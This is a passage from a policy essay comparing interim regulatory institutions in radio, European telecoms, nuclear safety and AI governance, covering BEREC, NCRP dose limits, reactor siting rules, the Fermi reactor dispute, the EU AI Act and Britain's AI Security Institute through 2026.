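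In 2009, Parliament and the governments compromised by creating the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC), with an office to provide professional and administrative support. The head of each national regulator had a seat on BEREC's board. National regulators and the Commission had to take "utmost account" of its opinions, but the regulators still made the decisions in their own countries. BEREC had its own staff and a firmer legal basis than the ERG, but it was still the same network, with the same people voting.

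The governments did accept some binding power, but they gave it to the Commission. Van Roosebeke (2012), in *EU Regulation of Mobile Termination Rates*, explains that the reform let the Commission turn a recommendation into a binding decision after a waiting period. He criticised the Commission's method for calculating mobile rates and thought there was a realistic chance that it would use this power to impose the method. In 2014 the Commission was still objecting to Germany's refusal to follow that method. EU Reporter noted that BEREC fully supported the Commission. BEREC could thus side against one of its own members, but it could not overrule that member.

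The dispute over rates ended when the EU set a single maximum rate for mobile calls and another for fixed calls, in force from July 2021. A 2026 review by the European Commission describes this as replacing "divergent national rates". The binding rule came more than 13 years after the common position and went further by also removing differences between countries.

BEREC itself changed much less. In 2016 the European Commission proposed strengthening BEREC's "role, capacity and decision-making powers". The 2018 law gave BEREC more tasks but left it a network of national regulators.

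### The Digital Networks Act

In 2026 the EU began debating a larger overhaul, the Commission's proposed Digital Networks Act. Telecompaper's *EU telecom industry, consumer groups step up lobbying on Digital Networks Act* reports that the GSMA, the mobile operators' lobby group, broadly supported plans to ease radio spectrum licensing. The GSMA also wanted the EU to withdraw more overlapping rules, such as those on privacy and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally.

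A coalition of internet rights, media and consumer groups wanted legislators to leave the net neutrality law unchanged. Netnod, which runs internet infrastructure in the Nordic countries, signed a joint statement warning that the proposal could weaken that law by absorbing it into a broader one, according to Telecompaper. In 2007 governments had argued about who should apply common rules, but this time much of the lobbying was about whether to keep or loosen rules that were already binding.

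### Timing, strength and refusal

Whether the radio conferences brought a law sooner depends on what would have happened without them. Interference might have become unbearable by 1923 and forced Congress to act then, or Congress might have acted in 1926 or 1927 anyway, but without an agreed text. The collapse of July 1926 explains the date of the Act better than the conferences do, since bills had stalled for years before it and one passed less than eight months after it. In Europe, the ERG's work gave the Commission evidence that voluntary coordination was uneven, but the proposal for an authority came from a review the Commission had already started. The long delay before a single cap on rates suggests that the network did little to speed it up.

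The Radio Act and the European cap were both stronger than the norms they replaced. The Act added penalties and an enforceable licence, although its public interest test was less precise than many of the conferences' technical rules. The cap was both more binding and more precise than the earlier norms. BEREC is the exception, because its opinions gained legal weight without becoming binding.

American stations could refuse to cooperate, and the voluntary system collapsed once enough of them did. In Europe, national regulators could ignore the common position, but phone companies still had to follow their own regulator's decisions. Governments could more easily tolerate failures of voluntary coordination because every market already had a regulator with the power to compel companies.

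The American interim period ended with a court ruling, a legal opinion and the interference that followed. In Europe, BEREC replaced the ERG in 2010, but voluntary coordination has only partly ended. The EU now has a binding rule on termination rates, while national regulators still decide many other questions themselves after taking account of BEREC's advice.

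## Nuclear energy

In 1954 Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that opened nuclear power to private companies. Its drafters copied the licensing provisions almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934 and left the safety standards to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built the country's nuclear weapons and had owned nearly all its reactors. The AEC already had advisers on radiation doses and on where to put reactors. It made the dose limits binding within two and a half years of the Act but didn't issue a rule on sites until 1962.

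### Radiation dose limits

In 1929 four professional societies and several makers of X-ray equipment formed an eight-member committee on protection from X-rays and radium. Like the American doctors' council on drugs, it was private, so it was not an interim institution in the full sense. The National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, published the committee's reports without endorsing them. In 1946 the committee became the National Committee on Radiation Protection (NCRP) and brought in members from government agencies.

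In 1934 the committee recommended a "tolerance dose" of 0.1 roentgen (a unit of exposure to X-rays and gamma rays) a day for the whole body. Its international counterpart chose 0.2 because the two groups had rounded similar figures differently. Experiments on fruit flies indicated that even small doses could damage reproductive cells and that offspring could inherit the damage. After the war the committee therefore replaced the term "tolerance dose", which implied that doses below the limit were harmless, with "maximum permissible dose", and it also halved the limit.

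| NCRP recommendation | Whole-body limit for workers | Roughly per year | Binding on private licensees from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 0.1 roentgen a day | 30 | Never |
| Agreed by 1948, published 1954 | 0.3 roentgen a week | 15 | February 1957 |
| January 1957, final text April 1958 | 5 rem a year on average | 5 | January 1961 |

For X-rays and gamma rays, one rem equals one roentgen. The last recommendation let a worker receive up to 12 rem in a single year if the lifetime total stayed within

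$$D = 5(N - 18)$$

where $D$ is the total in rem and $N$ is the worker's age. A 30-year-old could therefore have accumulated 60 rem.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had applied the radiation limits of the National Committee on Radiation Protection (NCRP) in its own plants since 1947, and it proposed them as rules for private companies 11 months after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It also proposed a limit for people living near a licensed plant, at a tenth of the workers' limit. The NCRP had refused to set such a limit for the whole population because it did not want to appear to protect workers less than everyone else.

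The binding rules were out of date when they took effect, because the NCRP had cut its recommended limit by two thirds a month earlier. It did so partly in response to public alarm about fallout from nuclear tests. In March 1954 radioactive ash from an American hydrogen bomb had fallen on a Japanese fishing boat, and in June 1956 the National Academy of Sciences had warned about genetic damage. The AEC did not make the lower limit binding until 1961, after many commenters on its draft had called the cut unnecessary.

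The delay probably did little harm, since most workers received much less than even the new limit. Willard Libby, the only scientist then active among the AEC's commissioners, reassured its chairman that "we now live within this new limit anyhow". His remark fits the pessimists' view that a body without powers tends to choose norms that people already meet. The NCRP set limits that seemed attainable because it feared discouraging the use of radioactive materials.

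But the committee also acted independently of the AEC. In 1947 it refused to let the agency review a handbook on X-rays before publication, and it twice lowered its own limits when no law required it to. The legal limit was harder to change, perhaps partly because of path dependence. In 2025 American rules still allowed workers 5 rem a year, although the international commission had recommended an average of 2 rem since 1990.

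### A formula for distance

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) created its Reactor Safeguard Committee in June 1947, according to *ACRS History*, an account by the present regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The members were outside experts who served part-time under the physicist Edward Teller. They could advise the AEC but not overrule it.

Teller thought that reactor designers could not learn by trial and error, as car and aircraft makers had, because one mistake might endanger a city. He therefore asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and show how they would prevent it. The committee then tried to think of a worse one. If it succeeded, the designers had to go back to their analysis. The committee's first engineer, who believed that safeguards should rest on experience, resigned after one meeting. According to the American Nuclear Society,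 Teller described the committee as unpopular but necessary.

Before 1954 the AEC also consulted the committee about a reactor it did not own. NRC's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom* describes how a North Carolina college wanted to put the first civilian reactor on its busy campus. The AEC had no process for approving other people's reactors and had to develop one.

By 1948 the committee had a rule of thumb for the area around a reactor where nobody should live:

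$$R = 0.01\sqrt{P}$$

Here $R$ is the radius in miles and $P$ is the reactor's thermal power, the heat it produces, in kilowatts. The committee assumed that an accident would release half of the radioactive products in the fuel, with no building to contain them. It set the boundary where a person in the path of the radioactive cloud would receive 300 roentgens, an extremely severe dose that was 1,000 times the weekly limit for workers at the time. People could live outside the boundary, but the committee wanted no large towns or important industrial centres close to it.

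A 50-megawatt reactor produces 50,000 kilowatts. The square root is about 224, so the radius is 2.2 miles. A 3,000-megawatt reactor, which produces enough heat to generate about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, produces 3 million kilowatts. The square root is about 1,732, so the radius is 17.3 miles.

The larger reactor's radius is only about eight times as long, but the land inside the circle grows in direct proportion to power:

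$$\pi R^2 = 0.0001\,\pi P$$

The small reactor needs about 16 square miles of empty land and the large one about 940. A company could not reduce the land needed by building several small plants instead, since reactors of any size need the same amount of land per megawatt.

### From isolation to containment

Utilities wanted their plants close to customers because long transmission lines were expensive. No company could have bought 940 square miles near a large city.

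General Electric put a large steel shell around a reactor at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Albany and two neighbouring cities. The shell took the reactor outside the formula, because the committee had assumed that nothing would stop the cloud. Almost every American power reactor designed afterwards had some kind of containment. The Indian Point plant had two layers because it was only 24 miles from New York City.

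Regulators then had to judge how much a damaged reactor's containment would leak. In 1958 the company planning a reactor at Elk River, Minnesota, calculated that a person who stayed at the boundary for eight hours after a bad accident could receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid. The advisers and the AEC's staff worried that approval would imply much too lax a standard. They still recommended the site, on condition that the company acquire more land and meet a limit on leakage. A few months later Clifford Beck, who led the staff's work on hazards, said he would be concerned if anyone received more than 200 rem to the thyroid.

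In 1959 the AEC proposed general guidance on where to build reactors. Small reactors would need a quarter of a mile of empty land around them, and larger ones half to three quarters of a mile. Large reactors would also have to be 10 to 20 miles from big cities. Companies objected that such figures would stick in the public's mind and be hard to change later, and the AEC withdrew the proposal.

The AEC's own advisers did not want binding numbers either. Teller's committee, by then called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told the AEC's chairman in the letter *Reactor Site Criteria* (1960) that it was premature to set numerical limits, especially in federal regulations. The committee's general criteria allowed a smaller empty area for a reactor beside a lake or a wide river. These experts feared that the law would fix numbers they did not yet trust, whereas optimists expect an interim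 institution's experts to ask for their norms to become law.

The 1962 rule set dose limits instead of distances. An applicant had to assume a major release inside the containment, calculate how much would leak out, and draw the boundary of the empty area so that someone standing there for the first two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. The whole-body limit was a twelfth of the dose in the 1948 formula, but a company could now meet it with a stronger building or better safety systems rather than more land. According to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, an unofficial account of reactor safety, utilities pressed manufacturers to add such systems so that the utilities could use smaller sites.

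Under the same law, the same agency took about two and a half years to issue binding dose limits and more than seven to issue a siting rule. One likely reason is that people had worked with the NCRP's dose limits for years, while containment had made the siting formula outdated. This is fairly good evidence that a tested norm helps a regulator act quickly once it has legal powers. But money probably mattered too, because most plants already met the dose limits, whereas a strict siting rule could have kept companies from building near their customers.

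### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler, president of Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. The site was on Lake Erie, 29 miles from Detroit and 30 from Toledo. The reactor, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, which makes new fuel as it runs. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn in air and explode on contact with water. It was to generate 100 megawatts of electricity. If it produced 300 megawatts of heat, the 1948 formula would have required about 94 square miles of empty land and water around it. The site covered 900 acres, or 1.4 square miles.

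The AEC had little experience with breeder reactors. In November 1955, the core of its small experimental breeder partly melted during a test. The operator misunderstood an instruction and used the slower of two ways to shut the reactor down, and the damage occurred within about two seconds. On June 6, 1956, the advisory committee wrote to the AEC that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the Michigan reactor could run without danger to the public.

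The members agreed on the letter but not on how likely further experiments were to settle the matter. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist on the committee, was about 95 per cent confident that they would, and he thought some colleagues were as little as 50 per cent confident. The most cautious members wanted a prototype at a remote site first. Brooks also saw the value of a prototype and warned that new technologies always produced surprises, many of them from details that looked trivial.

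The letter was confidential and became public almost by accident. On June 28 Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told a House subcommittee that the companies would break ground on August 8 and that he planned to attend, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant a permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read out the advisers' conclusions to support a request for more research money. Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, demanded the full letter. The AEC sent it to him on the condition that he keep it confidential, but he refused and returned it.

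The commissioners approved the permit on August 1 by three votes to one, with Murray against and the fifth member ill. The conditional permit allowed the companies to build the reactor but not run it until they had resolved the safety problems. The advisory committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, did not think the AEC had gone against the committee's advice, because the agency had tied the project to an expanded research programme. Critics replied that it would be hard to refuse an operating licence once the companies had spent tens of millions of dollars.

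Three trade unions with many members in the area challenged the permit. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the AEC, holding that the agency could leave the final safety finding until it decided on the operating licence. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and part of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the containment held. The accident was the kind of surprise Brooks had described, though it does not prove that the permit was a mistake.

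### The 1957 law

Anderson wanted the AEC to publish the advisers' reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed both. Its officials said that hearings would cause delay and that advisers would write less candidly if outsiders could read their reports. Most of the advisers did not want routine publication either.

Anderson succeeded by attaching his proposals to a bill the AEC badly wanted. Private insurers would not cover the full cost of a large reactor accident, and General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government helped. An AEC study put the worst case at 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. It described such an accident as extremely unlikely but acknowledged that nobody could calculate the odds. The Price-Anderson Act, which President Eisenhower signed in September 1957, provided up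 to $500 million of government coverage for each accident. It also made the advisory committee a statutory body, required it to review every power reactor, and opened its reports to the public.

The law codified the committee's existing role and gave it very little new power. Representative Chet Holifield proposed that an adverse committee report should prevent the AEC from issuing a licence, but the House overwhelmingly rejected his proposal, so the committee could still only advise. However, the AEC could no longer keep the committee's advice secret, which made overruling it politically harder.

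The fear about candour seems to have been exaggerated. The American Nuclear Society quotes Richard Meserve, a former NRC chairman, who credited the original committee with establishing a lasting willingness to give frank and unpopular views. Meserve had worked with the committee's successors and was hardly neutral, but he had also received their advice.

### One agency for promotion and safety

The 1954 Act required the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. NRC's *History* says the aim was to protect the public without imposing requirements so heavy that they would hold back the industry, and calls this difficult. Libby feared that "unnecessary regulation" would kill a great benefit to mankind at birth. In the AEC's first licensing division, the same staff wrote safety rules and helped companies enter the business.

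Members of Congress had considered creating two agencies in 1954, but nuclear experts were scarce and both agencies would have needed them. After the Fermi dispute, AEC officials also argued that good engineers would not join a body cut off from laboratories and research. David Toll, a staff lawyer for Anderson's committee, found these arguments persuasive in 1957, although he expected them to weaken once nuclear power became commercial.

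Nobody set a date for that, and the arrangement lasted another 18 years. In 1961 the AEC put regulation under a separate director who reported directly to the commissioners, which met some of the criticism. By the early 1970s the industry had grown quickly, and critics of nuclear power no longer trusted an agency that also promoted it. The 1973 oil crisis gave President Nixon another reason to act, because he wanted plants licensed faster. Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act in 1974, and in January 1975 the NRC took over regulation while a new energy research agency took over development. The advisory committee moved to the NRC intact.

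The shortage of experts was a reasonable argument for starting with one agency, but a sunset clause would have required Congress to review every few years whether experts were still scarce.

### Two preparatory commissions

When governments sign a treaty that creates an organisation, they often set up a preparatory commission so that the organisation can start work once enough countries have ratified the treaty. These commissions are meant to be temporary, but how long they last depends heavily on the treaty's terms.

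The commission that set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons, lasted about a year. It had representatives from 18 countries and began work in October 1956, when governments signed the agency's statute. It drafted a first programme and budget, recommended a headquarters and planned the first general conference. The statute came into force in July 1957. The conference met in Vienna that October, the agency's board took over, and the commission closed.

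The commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, also in Vienna, dates from November 1996 and is still provisional 30 years later. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions. To detect them, the commission planned a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and more than 300 of these 337 facilities are in operation. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles or gases. The commission spends roughly $130 million a year. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017.

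By 2025, 187 countries had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 178 had ratified it, but it had not entered into force. All 44 countries that the treaty lists as having nuclear technology must ratify it first, and nine had not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed; and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023.

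The IAEA's statute needed only 18 ratifications, including three from a group of five leading nuclear countries. Suppose each country has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying a treaty within ten years, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least three of five ratify is above 99 per cent. The chance that all 44 do is

$$0.95^{44} \approx 0.10$$

or about one in ten. Real governments watch each other, and a ban on testing asks more of nuclear powers than membership of an agency that also offers technical help. Even so, a rule that gives each of 44 countries a veto makes a long interim period likely.

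The optimists' claim about ignorance does not easily explain the case of the test ban commission. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents argued that monitors could miss small tests. The monitoring network was far from complete then. It is now nearly finished, but the Senate has not voted again. The commission had little data to offer in 1999, so it can hardly have caused that defeat. Pessimists might still say that governments have less reason to ratify now that they receive the data anyway.

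The commission can report that something exploded, but it cannot send inspectors to find out what it was. Under the treaty, members could demand an inspection at the site of a suspected test if 30 of the 51 countries on its executive council agreed. They cannot use this procedure until the treaty is in force.

### Answers to the four questions

| Question | Dose limits | Reactor committee | IAEA commission | Test ban commission |
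|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did binding rules come sooner? | Probably, once the 1954 Act gave the AEC the power | No clear sign | Hardly, since governments had already agreed the statute | No, the treaty is still not in force |
| Were they weaker or stronger than the interim norm? | The same for workers, with a limit for the public added | A lower dose at the boundary, but much shorter distances | Stronger, since the agency could inspect | Inspections would make them stronger |
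| Who could refuse? | Private users of radiation, until 1957 | The AEC, both before and after 1957 | Any country, by not joining | Any country, by not ratifying |
| What ended the interim period? | An AEC rule | A licensing law, then the Fermi dispute | A clause in the statute | Nothing yet |

Congress passed the 1954 law because companies wanted to build reactors and the government wanted them to. Neither group of American advisers brought the law about, but the advisers had more influence on the rules that followed.

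The Fermi dispute was the kind of opening Kingdon described, although it began with a permit rather than a disaster. Anderson also needed a bill that his opponents could not let fail. Without the insurance provisions, the AEC would probably have fought harder against publishing the committee's reports.

### The comparison with AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found researchers most optimistic about domestic safety regulation. Several of these studies recommend that developers set acceptable levels of risk in advance, report accidents and near misses, and answer to an outside body with technical expertise. One proposes requiring developers to show, as nuclear operators do, that their work keeps certain risks below a set threshold. Teller's committee made a similar demand of reactor designers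 before any law required it.

Researchers are more doubtful about an IAEA for AI. Inspectors can count and weigh uranium, but software is easy to copy and changes quickly. Governments led nuclear development from the start, while private companies lead in AI. Several researchers also point out that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

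The comparison with nuclear energy works better for computer chips than for software. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He suggests that the network of AI safety institutes could grow into an international AI agency, and that countries that refuse its safeguards would lose access to the best chips. This would give an interim institution a way to gain real power. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and anyone who steals a finished model can copy it without the chips that trained it.

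The role of private companies in AI also limits what the safety institutes can learn from Teller's committee. The AEC owned nearly all the reactors that the committee reviewed in its early years, so the committee did not need a company's consent to see the designs. The period after 1954 is a better match, because private companies were proposing reactors and the AEC wanted them to succeed. Even then, the advisers could get the information they needed, because no company could build a reactor without a permit.

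AI regulators face a problem much like the one behind the siting formula. Belfield describes rules that apply extra scrutiny to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, as thermal power was in 1948, and it is useful because officials can know it before a model is trained. Containment made a reactor's power a poor guide to the distance it needed, and better algorithms could do the same to computing power as a guide to what a model can do. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if that happened. Engineers had made large reactors safer than the formula implied, so the outdated formula mostly made companies set aside more land than necessary. An outdated computing threshold could instead let a dangerous model avoid the extra scrutiny.

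## AI bodies in Europe, Britain and other countries

The European Union started with an advisory group, which wrote principles for AI in 2019, and had a binding law five years later. Britain set up a technical institute in 2023 and promised a law in 2024, but still had none in December 2026. Australia, Canada and South Korea were working on binding rules before they had institutes, but only South Korea adopted them.

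### The EU's expert group

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The group could only advise. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019 set out seven requirements and a draft checklist, which more than 350 organisations helped test. The group published a revised checklist in July 2020 and then disbanded.

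Nine months later the Commission proposed the AI Act and wrote in the accompanying memorandum that the main requirements for high-risk systems derived from the group's guidelines. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

| Requirement of 2019 | What the AI Act did with it |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Duty: people must be able to oversee a high-risk system and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Duty: high-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure |
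| Privacy and data governance | Duty to manage training data properly, with privacy left mostly to the GDPR |
| Transparency | Duty: logs and instructions for high-risk systems, and disclosure when people deal with a chatbot |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Duty to check training data for bias, while inclusive design stayed voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary, though developers of general-purpose models must document energy use |
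| Accountability | Duty to keep records and report serious incidents, but no new right to compensation |

Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. For other systems, the Act merely encourages codes of conduct based on the group's guidelines. Under the Act, the maker of a film recommendation service can therefore ignore most of the seven requirements.

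The Commission also defended its requirements as "already state-of-the-art for many diligent operators", which fits the pessimists' view of voluntary norms. But careless companies now had to meet them too or face fines, so the law was stronger than the guidelines even where their content was similar.

It is less clear that the group sped up the law. In July 2019, while seeking the Commission's presidency, Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. The guidelines had come out three months earlier and gave officials a text to start from. The decision to legislate came with a change of leadership, as one would expect on the third view.

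### Metzinger's red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, was one of the few ethicists in the group. In April 2019 he wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that he and a colleague had spent months drawing up red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. His examples were lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. Other members wanted a more positive document, and the published guidelines listed only "critical concerns". Metzinger called the result "ethics washing", although he thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere.

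The AI Act later banned several practices from February 2025. They include social scoring, some forms of harmful manipulation, the untargeted collection of face images to build recognition databases, and most emotion recognition at work and in schools. Social scoring is the only one of Metzinger's three examples on the list, and that ban covers companies as well as governments. The Act excludes military uses, so it does not cover autonomous weapons. It also does not ban AI that people cannot control, but it requires high-risk systems to allow human oversight and developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks.

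Metzinger was right about the guidelines, but their lack of red lines did not stop the law from going further. In separate policy recommendations two months after the guidelines appeared, the group itself called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals. Members of the European Parliament then pushed for more bans than the Commission had proposed. This is evidence against a strong version of anchoring, at least where an elected body has several years to rewrite the text in public.

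### The code of practice

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators wrote most of the rules for these models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of these models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final Act kept a code but backed it with legal duties.

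Independent experts drafted the code with about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025, three weeks before the duties began to apply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models only, safety and security. A developer that follows the safety chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks. It then evaluates each model against the framework and reports to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. After a serious incident, the developer has two to 15 days to make an initial report, depending on the harm.

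Signing was voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, but it still has to meet the same legal duties.

Developers can rely on the code until the European standards bodies publish a formal standard for these models. A company that meets the standard will then be presumed to comply with the Act. The voluntary code therefore has a planned successor, unlike the NIST framework and the British institute's proposed best practice. However, the standards bodies have no binding deadline, so the code could remain in use for a long time.

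Under the EU's AI Act, the duties on developers of general-purpose models were binding for a year before anyone could enforce them at EU level. The AI Office's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. The Office can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

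### Delays to the AI Act

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on the same day in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a monthly review by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in May 2026 on fixed later dates and planned to adopt it before the August deadline. Under the Commission's proposal, the rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for most uses, and by August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. On that timetable, most of the expert group's requirements would first bind a company more than eight and a half years after the group wrote them.

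The deal tightened some rules and loosened others. According to Osborne Clarke, it added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It restored a duty to register systems that a company considers exempt from the high-risk rules, and it halved the grace period for labelling AI-generated content to three months. But it removed machinery from the Act's direct scope.

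The delay suggests that interim work on measurement would have been useful. The expert group settled which principles a law should contain, and most of them survived. But it did not work out how to measure whether a hiring system is accurate enough or a training set fair enough, and the lack of those measures later held up the law. Britain, by contrast, had a large technical staff but no statute for them to support.

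### The British institute's access to models

By October 2026 the AI Security Institute had more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026). A minister told MPs in December 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 frontier models (Parallel Parliament, *AI safety*, 2025). The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences, including protection for schools and hospitals, but the institute will get only part of this.

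At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to the institute. By May 2024 the House of Commons science committee had found that the institute had been unable to test some of them before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Wired-Gov reports that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that refused access, and to "stand ready to legislate quickly" if existing regulators lacked the necessary powers. Ministers could have named these developers without a new law, but they would have risked annoying companies whose cooperation they needed.

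In 2025 the government signed non-binding memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Access seems to have improved afterwards. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to both of Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The interruption in September 2026 showed how much of this depended on the US government. When testing of the newest models resumed in October, the Cabinet Office credited work with leading developers "and the US Government" (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) relayed press reports that British ministers were preparing to push for international regulation as the block ended.

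The institute's focus had narrowed by then. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they told Parliament that it concentrated on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on free speech, bias or discrimination (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A British law based on its methods would therefore overlap much more with the EU group's requirement for technical robustness and safety than with its requirement for diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

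### The missing bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the aim in vaguer words. By September, officials were reportedly drafting a bill to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the bill would also turn the safety institute into an arm's-length body, meaning a public body that ministers fund but do not run day to day.

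The bill did not appear. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed it because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration. The King's Speech of May 13, 2026 announced 37 bills, but Osborne Clarke found no mention of further AI regulation in it. One of the bills would let companies test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

Parliament did legislate on some harms from AI. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law two weeks before that speech, made it a crime to make or supply a tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images. It also gave ministers power to extend the Online Safety Act to illegal AI-generated content. These harms are visible in what a system produces, so Parliament could ban them without waiting for a new science of testing. Britain still lacked rules for frontier models, the subject the institute knew best.

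Pressure for such rules grew in September 2026. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and "a new oversight body with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was still "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

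### The October amendment

The government proposed the narrower measure on October 19, 2026, as an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose modestly, as helping the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

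Smith (2026), in the hostile article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the clause as much broader. Smith wrote that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and punish those that refused. The clause could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company or data centre relied on its model. Smith objected that Parliament would have very little time to examine such broad powers.

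If Smith's reading is right, the clause would give Britain the legal right of access that the institute has lacked since 2023, but only to models that important services depend on. Secondary legislation would determine how far the clause applied in practice. On November 30, the Prime Minister's Office was still describing the bill as one the government "will pass", so nobody had yet used these powers.

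*Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, mandatory incident reporting and any power to stop a release. The committee praised the institute's work but noted that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release", or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It recommended a combination of laws, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

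### The institute's warning and the minister's reply

On November 29, 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister about AI companies using AI to build their next models. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and published it. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute stressed its uncertainty but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

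This is the sort of influence optimists hope for. A technical body gave its judgement directly to the head of government, who put it before Parliament and credited his Conservative predecessor, Rishi Sunak, with founding the institute. Burnham then proposed four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026): human control, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and the use of AI for good purposes. He asked companies to cooperate and created a cabinet committee on AI. He sought international agreement on the guardrails but did not announce a British law to enforce them.

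Six days later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against such a law. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that Reynolds thought a legal duty to test models before release would be counter-productive, and feared that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

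Smith cites figures from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, that give some idea of the size of this risk. Compared with the United States, 7 per cent of model releases were delayed or withheld in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. The EU had a binding AI law and Britain did not, yet the difference was only four percentage points, and even that may have other causes, such as data protection rules. A stricter law than the EU's could have a larger effect. A developer that withheld a model would also lose its British customers for that model, so a threat to leave is more credible when few customers would be affected.

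### Preparation or excuse

The Tony Blair Institute's joint paper most clearly states the view that the British AI institute prepares the way for a law. It proposed a first bill that would build regulatory capacity and make well-resourced developers manage and report their risks. The AI institute would develop the standards needed to enforce those duties. The paper acknowledged that a new regulator might eventually be necessary and suggested that ministers could hold interim powers.

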